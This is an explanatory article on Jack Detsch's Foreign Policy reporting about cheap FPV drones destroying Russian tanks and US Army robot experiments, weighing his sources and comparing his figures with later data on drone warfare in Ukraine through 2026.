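# Jack Detsch's reporting on drones and autonomous warfare in the Russia-Ukraine war

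## Who Jack Detsch is and what he covered

Jack Detsch is a defense reporter at Politico, where he covers the Pentagon and the US armed services. From 2020 to 2024 he wrote for the magazine Foreign Policy, where his work included coverage of the war in Ukraine, which Russia escalated with a full-scale invasion in February 2022. By the third year of the full-scale war, both armies were flying very large numbers of drones. Detsch wrote about drones chiefly in two April 2024 articles: a news story about cheap Ukrainian drones that destroy Russian tanks, and a feature on the US Army's experiments with robots.

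He came to drones as a Pentagon correspondent, and his earlier beats help to explain which questions he put to his sources.

### From cybersecurity to the Pentagon

Detsch started out at two public radio stations in the San Francisco Bay Area and as an editorial assistant at The Diplomat, a magazine about Asia, where he covered subjects from military problems in South Asia to robotics. He then covered cybersecurity for Passcode, the Christian Science Monitor's security and privacy project. The newspaper's staff profile, *Jack Detsch*, credits him with breaking stories about a news app built by the Islamic State and the group's lists of Americans to kill. He later moved to the paper's Washington office and added intelligence and defense to his beat.

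He next worked for Al-Monitor, a news organization that covers the Middle East. According to Al-Monitor's profile, *Jack Detsch*, he examined US relations with the region through the Defense Department. In 2019 the Forum on the Arms Trade gave him an award for his coverage of the Trump administration's policy toward Yemen. He was therefore covering the arms trade before the Ukraine war drew wide attention to it.

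Detsch joined Foreign Policy in 2020 and left in 2024. At Politico, he and Daniel Lippman reported in April 2025 on senior Pentagon officials who lost their posts during an investigation of leaks. Military Reporters & Editors (2025), an association of defense journalists, gave the pair its prize for breaking news for that series. The series was not about drones, but it shows how much his reporting depends on sources inside the Pentagon.

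### Ukraine as a question of supply

Much of Detsch's Ukraine coverage dealt with the flow of weapons into the country. He was among the first reporters to get inside the International Donor Coordination Center, which Western countries set up after the 2022 invasion, according to Military Reporters & Editors. When he became a media fellow of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, he planned to write about Europe's attempts to revive its defense industry, the buildup of NATO battle groups and the Ukrainian civilians who support the front, according to the foundation's *Jack Detsch* page. His online threads from October 2022 to March 2024 dealt largely with artillery shells, cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs), stockpiles and aid.

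This explains much of how he later wrote about drones. He opened the tank article with Ukraine's growing reliance on drones "as it awaits more artillery ammunition" from the United States and others, presenting them as a substitute for whatever an army is short of.

Other writers in the same magazine took different approaches to drones, and readers can easily mistake their articles for his. Greenwood (2023), in *Ukraine's Drone War Is Cheap, Deadly, and Made in China*, looked at the crowdsourced donations behind Ukraine's surveillance drones. Jacoby (2024), in *How Ukraine’s Drone Industry Took Flight*, described a group of 12 volunteers who raise money online, buy components, print the small parts they cannot buy and assemble the aircraft in a Kyiv workshop. Wilde (2024), in an essay published on March 19, started from the same shortage as Detsch did three weeks later. Detsch did not argue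 a case, but Wilde argued that Western backers who overestimate drones and artificial intelligence risk hardening the stalemate that Ukraine needs to break.

The pieces on drones that are Detsch's own, or may be, make a short list.

- June 2022: Foreign Policy's *‘It’s Not Afghanistan’* (2022) concerned a dispute among Ukrainians over the Gray Eagle, a large American strike drone that Washington was considering sending. Front-line airmen doubted that it could survive Russian air defenses, while Ukraine's chief of staff took the other side. The reprint of the opening that circulates online carries no byline, so the article is only possibly his.
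- April 9, 2024: in Foreign Policy's *Ukraine’s Cheap Drones Are Decimating Russia’s Tanks* (2024), Detsch reported a NATO official's estimate that small piloted drones accounted for more than two-thirds of recent Russian tank losses. His other sources told him that the drones often miss and cannot replace artillery.
- April 2024: for his feature on the US Army, excerpted in Slashdot's *Will America's Next Soldiers Be Machines?*, Detsch described an exercise in which an infantry platoon fought armed ground robots and drones in a made-up city.
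- October 28, 2024: a Colorado radio station interviewed him about a trip to the country, in KOA's *Foreign Policy's Jack Detsch talks about his recent visit to Ukraine* (2024).

That is a small part of his work over four years. The 15 articles at the top of his archive page, Foreign Policy's *Jack Detsch*, date from the summer and autumn of 2024. Their lead pictures show Israeli airstrikes, sessions of the United Nations, the NATO summit and the American election campaign, but no drones. The pictures are only a rough guide to the articles' content, but they are consistent with his being a general Pentagon reporter who covered drones when the news required it.

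### The weapons

The word "drone" covers machines that have little in common, and several of the figures in Detsch's reporting apply to one kind only.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and steers it with a hand controller, often straight into the target. Armies made the early ones by attaching explosive charges to commercial racing drones. By May 2023, one Ukrainian non-profit group was making 1,000 a month for less than $500 each. The analyst Samuel Bendett told Foreign Policy that the normal range is about 10 kilometers (6 miles). Pilots therefore have to work fairly close to the front. Because the pilot watches a video feed until impact, nearly every attack leaves a recording, and soldiers on both sides post the good ones.

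The Week's *Death from above* defines a quadcopter as a drone with four rotors. Many FPV drones fit that definition, but in war reporting the word usually means a steadier, hovering camera drone used for surveillance and sometimes to drop grenades. Detsch used it in this sense when he mentioned FPV drones that had hit Russian quadcopters.

Loitering munitions are weapons that circle over an area until a target is chosen, then dive and explode. They differ from missiles, whose targets are fixed before launch. The term fits FPV drones loosely, since they typically make one short trip to a target that somebody has already spotted, but some writers include them because they also blow themselves up.

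The Shahed is an Iranian-designed, long-range, one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukraine. It is often called a loitering munition, but early in Russia's use of it, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) judged that it was larger and noisier than many such weapons and apparently could not loiter for long or change course in flight. Those traits make it easier to shoot down, and Russia has responded by launching it in large numbers. A Center for Strategic and International Studies brief (CSIS, 2025) described a campaign of nightly attacks meant to saturate Ukrainian air defenses and wear down civilian morale. Russia now mass-produces the drones itself, with Western electronics and essential Chinese components. Shaheds and FPV drones pose different problems for defenders, who can hear a Shahed coming from far off and shoot at it with machine guns, whereas an FPV drone appears over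 a trench or vehicle, flown by a pilot who can swerve.

Detsch measured all of this against the 155 mm shell, the standard NATO artillery round, named for its diameter. Ukraine was short of these shells in early 2024. An ordinary shell has no camera, pilot or radio link, so nobody can correct its path after it is fired, but an enemy also can't jam it as they would a drone, by drowning out its signal with noise.

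### Who decides to strike

Specialists sort weapons by a person's role in a strike. With a human in the loop, the weapon strikes only after a person authorizes the strike. With a human on the loop, it can strike without authorization, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and strikes targets without human authorization or supervision.

The scale concerns who chooses the target, regardless of who steers the weapon. An FPV drone under a pilot's control clearly has a human in the loop. A Shahed has no pilot, but someone chooses its destination before launch, so the human is not out of the loop. The moral argument concerns machines that would choose targets themselves. Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), an event on Paul Scharre's book about autonomous weapons, reduced the debate to whether machines should make life-and-death decisions outside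 human control.

Autonomous warfare in Ukraine was still mostly a question about the future when Detsch wrote. Two months before his tank article, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had studied both sides' drones. Its report, *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), found that humans still piloted most of them and that they were not broadly networked together.

### How he sources a story

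In the tank article, Detsch drew on videos from social media and on unnamed officials, a named general and think-tank analysts, whose knowledge and aims differed.

The two most striking percentages came from a NATO official who spoke anonymously under the alliance's rules. One was the share of tank losses due to FPV drones. The other was the rate at which Ukrainian gunners bring down Shaheds with machine guns and other small weapons, which the official put at about 80 percent. Someone in that position may see Ukrainian tallies and allied intelligence that outsiders can't. But the article doesn't say who did the counting, which months it covered, or how anyone established which weapon had finished off a given tank. That is hard to establish because, as the analyst Rob Lee told Detsch, a single tank can take ten or more drones to kill. NATO also wasn't neutral. In April 2024 it wanted its members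 to keep arming Ukraine, and evidence that Ukraine made good use of cheap weapons presumably helped. The numbers could still be right, but they are one anonymous official's estimates.

A Ukrainian official, also unnamed, told Detsch that nothing replaces a 155 mm shell. Ukrainian officials know better than anyone what their gunners lack, but they also had an obvious motive to say so to an American magazine while Washington was holding up the money for ammunition. "A Ukrainian official" may also speak for fewer people than the phrase suggests. In the Gray Eagle dispute of 2022, two Ukrainian pilots with the call signs Moonfish and Juice told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, that the aircraft would soon be shot down over the Donbas and was too expensive to risk there. They stressed that they did not speak for the military leadership, which hoped to acquire four. A reporter who had reached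 only the pilots or only the leadership would have taken one side's view for the Ukrainian position.

General Randy George, then the US Army's chief of staff, told Detsch on the record that the Army could not buy a drone and expect to keep it in its formations for 20 years. Few sources are better on the Army's buying plans, and because he gave his name, Congress and the press can hold him to his words. But he did not witness the fighting in Donetsk, and a service chief who wants freedom to buy in small batches and frequently switch models has a reason to emphasize how fast drones go out of date.

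The analysts had less at stake and raised most of the doubts. Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, visits Ukrainian units at the front and can ask soldiers how often their drones work. His last trip before the article was in November 2023, five months earlier, which is a long gap when, as CNAS found, each side adapts quickly to the other. Such visits also depend on the goodwill of the host units, which probably affects what a visitor sees. Bendett, who studies Russia at the think tank CNA, warned Detsch that outsiders probably see only a fraction of what happens. His warning also applies to the videos, since soldiers have much more reason to post hits than misses. Detsch partly corrected for this by describing clips of failures, including one of a drone that stuck in the front window of a minivan and did not explode.

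Detsch's article describes the drone war from Washington and Brussels, with help from people who had been closer to it. He quoted no Russians, drone makers or engineers, and described no scenes from the front that he had witnessed himself. The closest he came to quoting a drone pilot was quoting a post on X by Anton Ptushkin, a documentary filmmaker who had shot "cinematic" footage with FPV drones before the war.

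Detsch's own opinion is harder to identify because he seldom argues in his reporting. The headline is weak evidence, since editors usually write headlines, but it is fair to read a few unsourced sentences in the tank article as his own view. He called the all-out use of cheap drones a sign of "increasingly desperate measures." He compared the drones to the improvised explosive devices of the Iraq War and wrote that they "have revolutionized the battlefield—for now." Two months earlier, researchers at CNAS had rejected the word "revolutionary" and called the change evolutionary. The two views differ less than the wording suggests, because Detsch added "for now" and wrote that the drones' long-term effectiveness was unclear. He ended with Bendett's remark that nothing moves on the Ukrainian battlefield any longer without the risk of a drone finding and hitting it, when he could have ended on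 the shortage of shells. Most likely, he thought drones had changed the fighting a great deal, declined to predict how long this would last, and accepted his sources' view that drones were no substitute for artillery. He offered no opinion in that article on whether a machine should ever choose the target.

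## Cheap drones against tanks, and the shortage of shells

Detsch reported in Foreign Policy on April 9, 2024, that Ukraine's army, short of shells, had largely turned to FPV drones to attack tanks. The subheading said experts did not see the drones as a long-term answer to the shortage of artillery rounds, and much of the article explains why.

Detsch took most of his numbers from three people and gave two more without attribution.

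| Figure | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| More than two-thirds | Share of the Russian tanks Ukraine destroyed "in recent months" that fell to FPV drones | An unnamed NATO official |
| $400 | Price of an off-the-shelf FPV drone | Detsch, no source given |
| 10 pounds (4.5 kg) or more | Explosives that many FPV drones can carry | Detsch, no source given |
| About 10 km (6 miles) | Normal range of an FPV drone | Samuel Bendett, CNA |
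| Under 50 percent | Overall accuracy of FPV drones | Rob Lee, Foreign Policy Research Institute |
| 10 or more | FPV drones it can take to kill one tank | Rob Lee |
| About 80 percent | Hit rate against Shaheds with machine guns and other small-caliber weapons | The NATO official |

Detsch's $400 price and 10-pound payload probably describe different drones. Jajcay, who volunteered with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months, wrote in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the common types carry a charge of no more than 1.5 kilograms, a third of Detsch's figure. The Economist's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024), published two months before Detsch's article, described research by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. The researchers argued that a drone with a good chance of knocking out an armored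 vehicle needs infrared sensors for night missions, a better radio, a larger antenna and enough thrust to lift 5 kilograms of explosive. Such a drone could carry 10 pounds, but it is unlikely to cost $400.

### The cost of killing a tank

Lee told Detsch that the first few drones usually fail to kill a tank and that "it can take 10 or more." Ten drones at $400 each cost $4,000. But Lee also put accuracy below 50 percent, so if he meant ten hits rather than ten launches, killing a tank would take more than 20 drones and cost more than $8,000.

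The quotation allows both readings. In the Foreign Policy article, it follows a sentence about drones that get past Russian defenses but still fail to deal a fatal blow. That placement favors the reading of ten hits, although Detsch, rather than Lee, chose it.

Jajcay's own statistics imply a slightly higher cost. In 43 percent of his team's sorties the drone reached the intended target and exploded, and each sortie used about $500 of materiel. At those rates, ten hits take about 23 launches and cost a little under $12,000. He also gave a success rate of 20 to 30 percent, but that includes missions the team declined to fly, which used no drones. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off. Technicians could fix some and stripped many others for parts, so a unit would have to buy more drones than it launched.

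All of these sums are tiny compared with the price of a tank. Defense News (2025) framed NATO's choice as $500 drones or $5 million tanks, and $12,000 is about a quarter of one percent of $5 million. But that comparison overstates the drone's advantage, because a commander facing a tank chooses between a drone and some other weapon that could stop it, and the tank's price is the same either way.

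### Which weapon gets the credit

The two-thirds figure depends on which weapon the NATO official credited when several had hit the same tank. For example, a mine might break a tank's track, shellfire might drive out the crew, and a drone might set the empty vehicle alight an hour later. The tank would count as a drone kill if credit went to the last weapon to hit it, but as a mine kill if credit went to the weapon that took it out of the fight.

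Detsch noted that some drones hit tanks whose crews had already abandoned them. Those strikes can keep Russia from towing the tanks away and repairing them, but they do not stop an attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the war daily, repeated the official's claim on April 10 and put "destroy" and "destroyed" in quotation marks.

The vast majority of sorties by Jajcay's unit went against targets that another weapon had already hit, usually a mortar or a munition dropped from a reusable drone. In fewer than 10% of missions, an FPV drone did something no other weapon could have done. Jajcay served on only one team and was not counting tanks, so his proportions cannot correct NATO's. They do suggest that crediting each kill to the last weapon that hit the target would favor drones. Counting kills from video would also favor them, because FPV drones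 film their own strikes and mines do not.

The drones' share of tank kills can also rise without the drones getting any better. If, hypothetically, drones kill 60 tanks in a month and all other weapons kill 60, the drones' share is half. If a shortage of shells and missiles then cuts the other weapons' kills to 30, the drones' share rises to two-thirds on the same 60 kills, while the total falls from 120 tanks to 90. Ukraine was short of shells when the official spoke, so part of the two-thirds figure may reflect artillery killing fewer tanks.

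Even so, later estimates make the official's figure believable. The Australian Army Research Centre attributed 60 to 70 percent of Russia's equipment losses to tactical drones. That estimate is similar to the NATO figure but doesn't confirm it, because it covers all types of tactical drones and equipment, and counts damaged equipment as well as destroyed.

### Why a drone is not a shell

Detsch wrote that drones could not match artillery's rate of fire or explosive effect and "can also be more expensive." The Ukrainian official who defended the 155 mm shell told him that using drones instead was like swapping a Kalashnikov for a small gun. According to the Institute for the Study of War, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the German newspaper Bild, in an interview published the next day, that drones could not replace artillery, air defenses or long-range missiles. Both Zelensky and the official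 wanted more Western ammunition, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Jajcay, who had no such motive, agreed with them. In the best conditions his team took about 15 minutes from request to strike, while a well-trained mortar crew can hit a target in under five. At 15 minutes each, the 23 launches in the example above would take one team nearly six hours. Several teams could work faster, but in busy sectors up to a dozen teams shared a handful of radio frequencies, and some waited half an hour for a free one. Jajcay could not recall any strike on a target beyond mortar range.

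The claim about cost is harder to check, because Detsch gave no price for a shell. It clearly holds for mortars, because a round costs less than $100 and an FPV sortie costs $500. For a 155 mm gun, it depends on how many shells a crew fires for each tank it stops, and Detsch gave no figure for that either.

Bad weather hurts drones more than it hurts guns. Detsch noted that cheap cameras make the drones hard to aim at night or under cloud, and this was still true in late 2026. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*, reported that the drone forces' daily count fell from 688 to 437 on November 13, when Russian troops attacked under fog toward Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. The count fell by more than a third when Ukraine badly needed the drones, though many still hit their targets.

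In the summer of 2025, RUSI airpower researcher Justin Bronk explained why Ukraine relied on FPV drones anyway. He wrote in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* that many Ukrainian commanders still prized guided anti-tank missiles and anti-tank artillery rounds, which respond faster and knock out vehicles more reliably, but FPV drones were far easier to get. The drones also suited a front that hardly moved, where a slow or failed strike does little harm because the crew can try again.

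### Machine guns and microphones

Ukraine was also improvising defenses against Shahed drones because it was short of air defense missiles. Detsch described a network of microphones, much like those in a phone, that detects incoming weapons and can determine their type, direction and trajectory from sound alone. Troops had also fitted heavy weapons with sensors to shoot the Shaheds down.

Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* describes how the network began. When the Shaheds first appeared, Ukrainian troops strapped cellphones to utility poles and trees, switched on the microphones and linked the phones together. Purpose-built sensors came later. Shaheds fly so low that even a radar on a tower or hilltop may detect one only a few kilometers away, but cheap microphones can cover a wide area and track the drone as it passes from one to the next. Gun crews need that warning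 because their weapons have a short range.

It is unclear whether the NATO official's 80 percent is a share of the Shaheds that gunners fired at or of all those that came over, which would be a much greater achievement. Meduza judged in mid-2026 that ordinary small arms and anti-aircraft guns cannot reliably stop low-flying drones that maneuver. A Shahed on a fixed course is an easier target, so the official may still have been right about 2024.

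By 2026 Ukraine was relying less on guns. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* covered a raid on May 13 and 14, 2026, in which Russia launched 1,567 attack drones. Ukraine's air force reported shooting down or suppressing 1,473, or 94 percent, which left 94 drones that got through. An adviser to the defense minister credited interceptor drones, which hunt other drones in the air, with about 30 percent of the kills. One common model costs around $2,300, compared with at least $35,000 for a basic Shahed.

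### Russia's tanks and Russia's men

Lee told Detsch that if Ukraine kept destroying tanks at the same rate and Russia kept sending in replacements, Russia could lose its numerical edge in armor and find offensives harder. But Russia still had more troops. "The issue is that Russia's getting a lot of manpower," Lee said.

Russia kept attacking, but mostly with infantry instead of tanks. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes a Ukrainian platoon commander who kept his T-72 tank under netting near the front and effectively used it as fixed artillery. Lee told Reuters that small infantry assaults had largely replaced attacks led by armor, though tanks still fought in cities and in bad weather. He thought it was too early to dismiss tanks, because another technical change could let armies maneuver again. Yehor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former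 member of parliament, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Russians once attacked in groups of 30 to 50 but now came in groups of two to four.

With fewer tanks in the open, analysts began to measure drones by the casualties they caused. Reuters cited a French Institute of International Relations report that put drones' share of casualties at under 10 percent in 2022 and up to 80 percent in 2025. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, gave 75 to 85 percent for the front line in June 2026. Jajcay thought a lower claim of 60 to 70 percent was broadly accurate, but noted that it covers all types of drones, not just FPVs.

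The share of Russian casualties attributed to drones varies widely depending on which Ukrainian total is used. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the defense ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January 1 and October 25, all from strikes recorded on video. The ministry counted 33,961 for April. The defense minister at the time put all Russians killed or seriously wounded that month at 35,203, which would make the drones' share 96 percent. His total probably also came largely from video, which would explain why drones account for nearly all of it. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* gives a broader count by Ukraine's General Staff for November 2026, and drones caused about half of that total if they kept up their October pace. The evidence safely supports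 the claim that drones cause most casualties, but the data aren't precise enough to put the share at 80 percent.

Lee's point about manpower had weakened by then. He told The Kyiv Independent in 2026 that Russian tactics depend on a large advantage in men and that a smaller advantage would affect the fighting. The newspaper reported that Ukraine was killing or seriously wounding more Russian soldiers than Russia could recruit. Russia took 141 square kilometers in April 2026 and, if the minister's total is right, had about 250 men killed or seriously wounded per square kilometer.

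Drones are only one reason for such losses. Russian losses were higher in October 2026 than in any earlier month of the war, and Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging*, attributed some of them to Russian commanders who had orders to take ground by a set date and could not call off failing attacks. His source was a Ukrainian corps fighting those troops, so it was not neutral.

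### From workshops to millions a year

The industry behind the drones began with the crowdfunding and volunteer workshops that Greenwood and Jacoby described in Detsch's magazine. It grew very quickly, but the published totals conflict:

- **Plan for 2024:** about 1 million drones. Zelensky announced it in late 2023, as Firsov recalled to RBC-Ukraine.
- **2024:** more than 2 million FPV drones and 100,000 long-range attack drones, according to Zelensky, whom Bronk cited for RUSI.
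- **2025:** a target of 4.5 million drones, also from Bronk. Horowitz and colleagues estimated actual output at 4 million "robotic and autonomous systems."
- **June 2026:** Horowitz and colleagues expected 5 to 6 million for the year. The same month a senior defense ministry official said that 4 million a year was nowhere near enough and that 20 million was possible if allies helped, according to Korshak (2026), in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*.
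- **July 2026:** 10 million a year, with a goal of 20 million. Zelensky gave both numbers, as reported by Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*.
- **November 2026:** 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year, by Firsov's estimate.

Some of the difference between the estimates comes from what each person counted. Firsov left out bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors, and adding them would bring his estimate close to Zelensky's. Neither fits the 5 to 6 million that Horowitz and colleagues expected. Output may have jumped in the second half of the year, or officials seeking foreign money may have quoted what the factories could make if they were funded. Horowitz and colleagues put the unused capacity of Ukraine's defense industry at $25 billion to $40 billion.

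Deliveries are a firmer but narrower measure. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reported that the ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline, and it covers one agency's deliveries, not national production. Still, production is clearly rising. Even the lowest estimate for 2026 is five times the plan Zelensky announced a few months before Detsch's article.

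Russia has also increased its drone production, so Ukraine's output has not made it the only side with drones. RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukrainian intelligence believed Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026.

Russia and Ukraine both still buy drone parts from China. In the first year of the full-scale war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components, according to Horowitz and colleagues, and by 2025 the share had fallen to around 38 percent. China can still hurt production, as the price of fiber-optic cable shows. Some drones trail this cable behind them in place of a radio link, and both armies import most of it from China, often from the same suppliers. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500. Russia suffered more because it flies more of these drones, but a similar jump in the price of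 motors or cameras would hurt Ukraine too.

### Did drones turn the war?

Bronk accepted that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses in men and vehicles, but he objected to the lesson that NATO armies might draw from this. Russia, he argued, has the best counter-drone defenses in the world, and only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reach their targets. The more Ukraine relies on drones, the more Russia can concentrate on stopping them, and by 2025 it was locating drone crews and killing them with artillery, glide bombs and drones of its own. Ukraine led the world in drone warfare and was still slowly losing ground. NATO also has an alternative that Ukraine lacks, because its air forces can drop guided bombs costing $20,000 to $30,000 each once they have broken through the enemy's air defenses.

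In the RUSI essay, Bronk wrote that drones killed Russian troops who had been slowed by minefields and forced to spread out by artillery, missiles and bombs. Without those other weapons, he argued, Russia would find the drones much easier to handle. He extended the argument to Asia in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs. He wrote that cheap drones do well in Ukraine because neither side controls the air and both hold thinly manned lines, but that aircraft, warships and missiles would decide a war with China.

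Within months the war seemed to undercut one of Bronk's reasons for thinking that drones fall short, which was Ukraine's steady retreat. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, which Horowitz and colleagues attributed largely to the growth of its drone operations. Russian advances had mostly stalled by the spring. Kofman, Massicot and Evans (2026), in *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot*, also argued that Ukraine's drones had changed the war's momentum. But such judgments quickly go out of date. As recently as December 2025, Kirichenko (2025) had concluded the opposite in *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*.

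The case for drones as the turning point also depends heavily on types of drone that Detsch's article did not cover. Much of what changed in 2026 happened 20 to 200 kilometers behind the front, where Ukraine hit air defenses, fuel depots, command posts and supply trucks. One drone it used there, the Hornet, costs around $5,000 and flies up to 200 kilometers, about 20 times the range Bendett gave for an FPV drone. Russian setbacks also helped Ukraine. Russian forces had lost access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, and The Kyiv Independent cited a Ukrainian drone operator's estimate that a four-month drive to recruit students as Russian drone pilots had reached only 16 percent of its target.

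Detsch's sources questioned whether drones can stand in for artillery, and events in 2026 did not prove them wrong. Drones made it very dangerous to cross open ground, which favors the defender. They are less useful for taking ground, because troops in basements and bunkers are hard to kill with a small charge. Meduza found in mid-2026 that an advance of a hundred meters could take days or weeks to prepare, and that artillery and aircraft with glide bombs still did a significant share of that work.

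## What the US Army took from the war

A few days before the tank article, Foreign Policy published Detsch's feature "America's Next Soldiers Will Be Machines." He reported it from Fort Irwin, a US Army training base in California's Mojave Desert. On April 16, 2024, he posted an online thread from the same base about what the Army was learning from Ukraine. Both pieces depend heavily on what the Army chose to show and tell him.

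### The fight for a made-up city

The feature describes part of Project Convergence Capstone 4, an experiment with 4,000 participants from the US services and six allied militaries, according to The Nation (2024). The land phase ran at Fort Irwin from March 11 to 20, 2024. Lieutenant Isaac McCurdy's infantry platoon played the enemy and hid in the houses of Ujen, a fictional city.

According to the excerpts on Slashdot, a handful of eight-wheeled robots drove in and shot up the houses. Drones that had loitered overhead for hours dropped foam footballs, which stood in for bombs, directly on McCurdy's team. Robot dogs searched the houses to make sure they were clear.

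McCurdy told Detsch that a person who comes under fire has "a human response." A robot carries a bigger gun than a soldier can, he said, and "it's not going to just die when you shoot a center mass," the middle of the body. This is one lieutenant's impression of a mock battle, but rifle fire does work partly by making people take cover, and a robot has no reflex to do so.

The wheeled robots began as cargo carriers. The U.S. Army's *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* calls the basic model a "robotic mule." Armed robots were still experimental, according to *Human-Machine Integration* (Young and Winstead, 2025), an article in the Army's magazine *Infantry*. The armed version usually carried a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired remotely.

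According to Slashdot's summary of the feature, the Army had not yet tested the robots with live ammunition or in colder weather. But Young and Winstead wrote that the experiment included the Army's first battalion-level live-fire exercise with robots, and a Defense News reporter who watched an assault on a village there described a large drone dropping three 60 mm mortar rounds on a roof. Detsch may have been writing only about the robots in the fight he saw, where live rounds could not be used because real soldiers played the enemy.

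The lack of cold-weather tests probably matters more. Young and Winstead listed battery power among the robots' problems, and cold drains batteries, so a desert exercise in March is poor evidence of how the robots would perform in a Ukrainian winter.

### A robot in the most dangerous spot

In the excerpts on Slashdot, Detsch wrote that the Army wanted robots, rather than teenage privates fresh out of training, to take the most dangerous positions in a fight. General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, which plans the service's future forces, used the slogan "We will never again trade blood for first contact." Soldiers at the front often discover the enemy by being shot at, and Rainey wanted robots to draw that first fire instead. Detsch wrote that the Army aimed to gain the advantage before China or Russia did, not to replace all its soldiers.

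He also reported that the Army was considering a proposal to add a platoon of robots to its armored brigades, the formations built around tanks. The excerpt puts such a platoon at the equivalent of 20 to 50 human soldiers, which could suggest a unit with no people in it. The experimental platoon at Fort Irwin, which the Army designed for infantry brigades, had 18 soldiers. Young and Winstead gave its layout:

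| Part of the platoon | Soldiers | Main machines |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 4 | Two light vehicles for the platoon's leaders |
| Air section | 5 | A reconnaissance drone, a drone that drops munitions, and loitering munitions |
| Ground section | 9 | Three armed wheeled robots, two robot dogs and two small reconnaissance drones |

Each armed robot needed an operator and a gunner, so three machine guns required six soldiers. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to General Randy George, told Defense News that the Army was asking how to use robots without taking any riflemen off the line to control them. The experimental platoon had taken 18 infantry soldiers off the line, which moved them farther from the enemy but did not save manpower.

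Drones did better than ground robots in exercises. Young and Winstead wrote that the air section destroyed whole platoons and armored vehicles before any soldier had fired. The ground robots drew fire away from soldiers, but operators had trouble controlling them at a distance and sometimes needed a drone overhead to relay the signal. The riflemen behind them also tended to open fire too early, so the robots did not make first contact. Training could fix the early firing, but radio range is a harder problem. These results all come from mock battles, and Young and Winstead wanted to help other units adopt robots, so they had more reason to play up the successes than the faults.

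A cavalry troop ran into a similar problem in July 2024. Its soldiers tried to direct four robotic combat vehicles from two crewed control vehicles and found that they needed a third, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units*.

The Army asked Congress for $33 million in its 2025 budget to start equipping infantry and armored units with robots, its first request of this kind. Benjamin Jensen, who studies wargames at CSIS, told Defense News that he was optimistic but that new formations often take years to build "outside of a major war." So far he has been right about the slow pace. Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* gave fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, as the target for the first platoon. In October 2026 the Army was still setting up units to test autonomous warfare,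 according to Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026). Fletcher's *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026) reported that the Army had also just created the job of robotics technician, a specialist who advises commanders on how to use the machines.

Progress is easier to see in breaching, the job of clearing a lane through mines, wire and earth barriers. At Fort Irwin in March 2024, a robot launched a line charge, a string of explosives that blasts a path through a minefield, but the charge did not explode as intended. A year later, Rainey still listed breaching, along with clearing buildings, among the tasks he wanted robots to do (Defense One, *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers*, 2025). By early 2026, an uncrewed Ripsaw M5 vehicle running Overland AI software had towed and fired such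 a charge autonomously while a quadcopter laid a smoke screen (The Washington Times, 2026). Soldiers tested more breaching machines at Fort Bragg that August (Oliverio, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026). Breaching is a good first job for robots because it is extremely dangerous and its steps are fairly predictable.

### Phones, cheap drones and command posts

In a thread on April 16, Detsch passed on three lessons about how American soldiers could survive against an enemy with drones and sensors like those in Ukraine.

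**Phones reveal positions.** Detsch described a helicopter that the opposing side found through its pilot's iPhone. Two months earlier, The Spokesman-Review's *What the Pentagon has learned from two years of war in Ukraine* gave a fuller account from the same base. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commanded the training center, said an Apache pilot had evaded the air defenses in a simulated attack. The soldiers playing the enemy worked out the route only after checking commercially available phone data and finding a device crossing the desert at 120 miles per hour.

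In Taylor's version, the phone revealed the helicopter's route afterward but did not get the helicopter shot down. An enemy could still use that information to wait for the next helicopter on the same route. Taylor also gave a deadlier example from Ukraine, where rockets killed almost 90 Russian soldiers in 2022 in buildings that were giving off electronic signals.

The two accounts are so similar that the Army was probably telling visiting reporters the same prepared story. The story may well be true, but Detsch's thread isn't independent confirmation.

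**A cheap drone can destroy an expensive aircraft.** Miller's example was a $1,500 drone against an aircraft worth millions. The comparison leaves out how many drones miss, and an aircraft parked in the open is a much easier target than one in flight. Still, drones were a danger to American troops. In January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three US soldiers in their living quarters in Jordan, and officials said it had probably gone undetected.

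**Command posts must shrink.** An enemy can find a headquarters full of people, radios and vehicles by its heat and radio signals. The thread described a cut from 326 troops to eight as a 95 percent reduction, but it is about 97.5 percent. If the other 318 did the same work from somewhere else, the Army had spread out its headquarters more than it had shrunk it.

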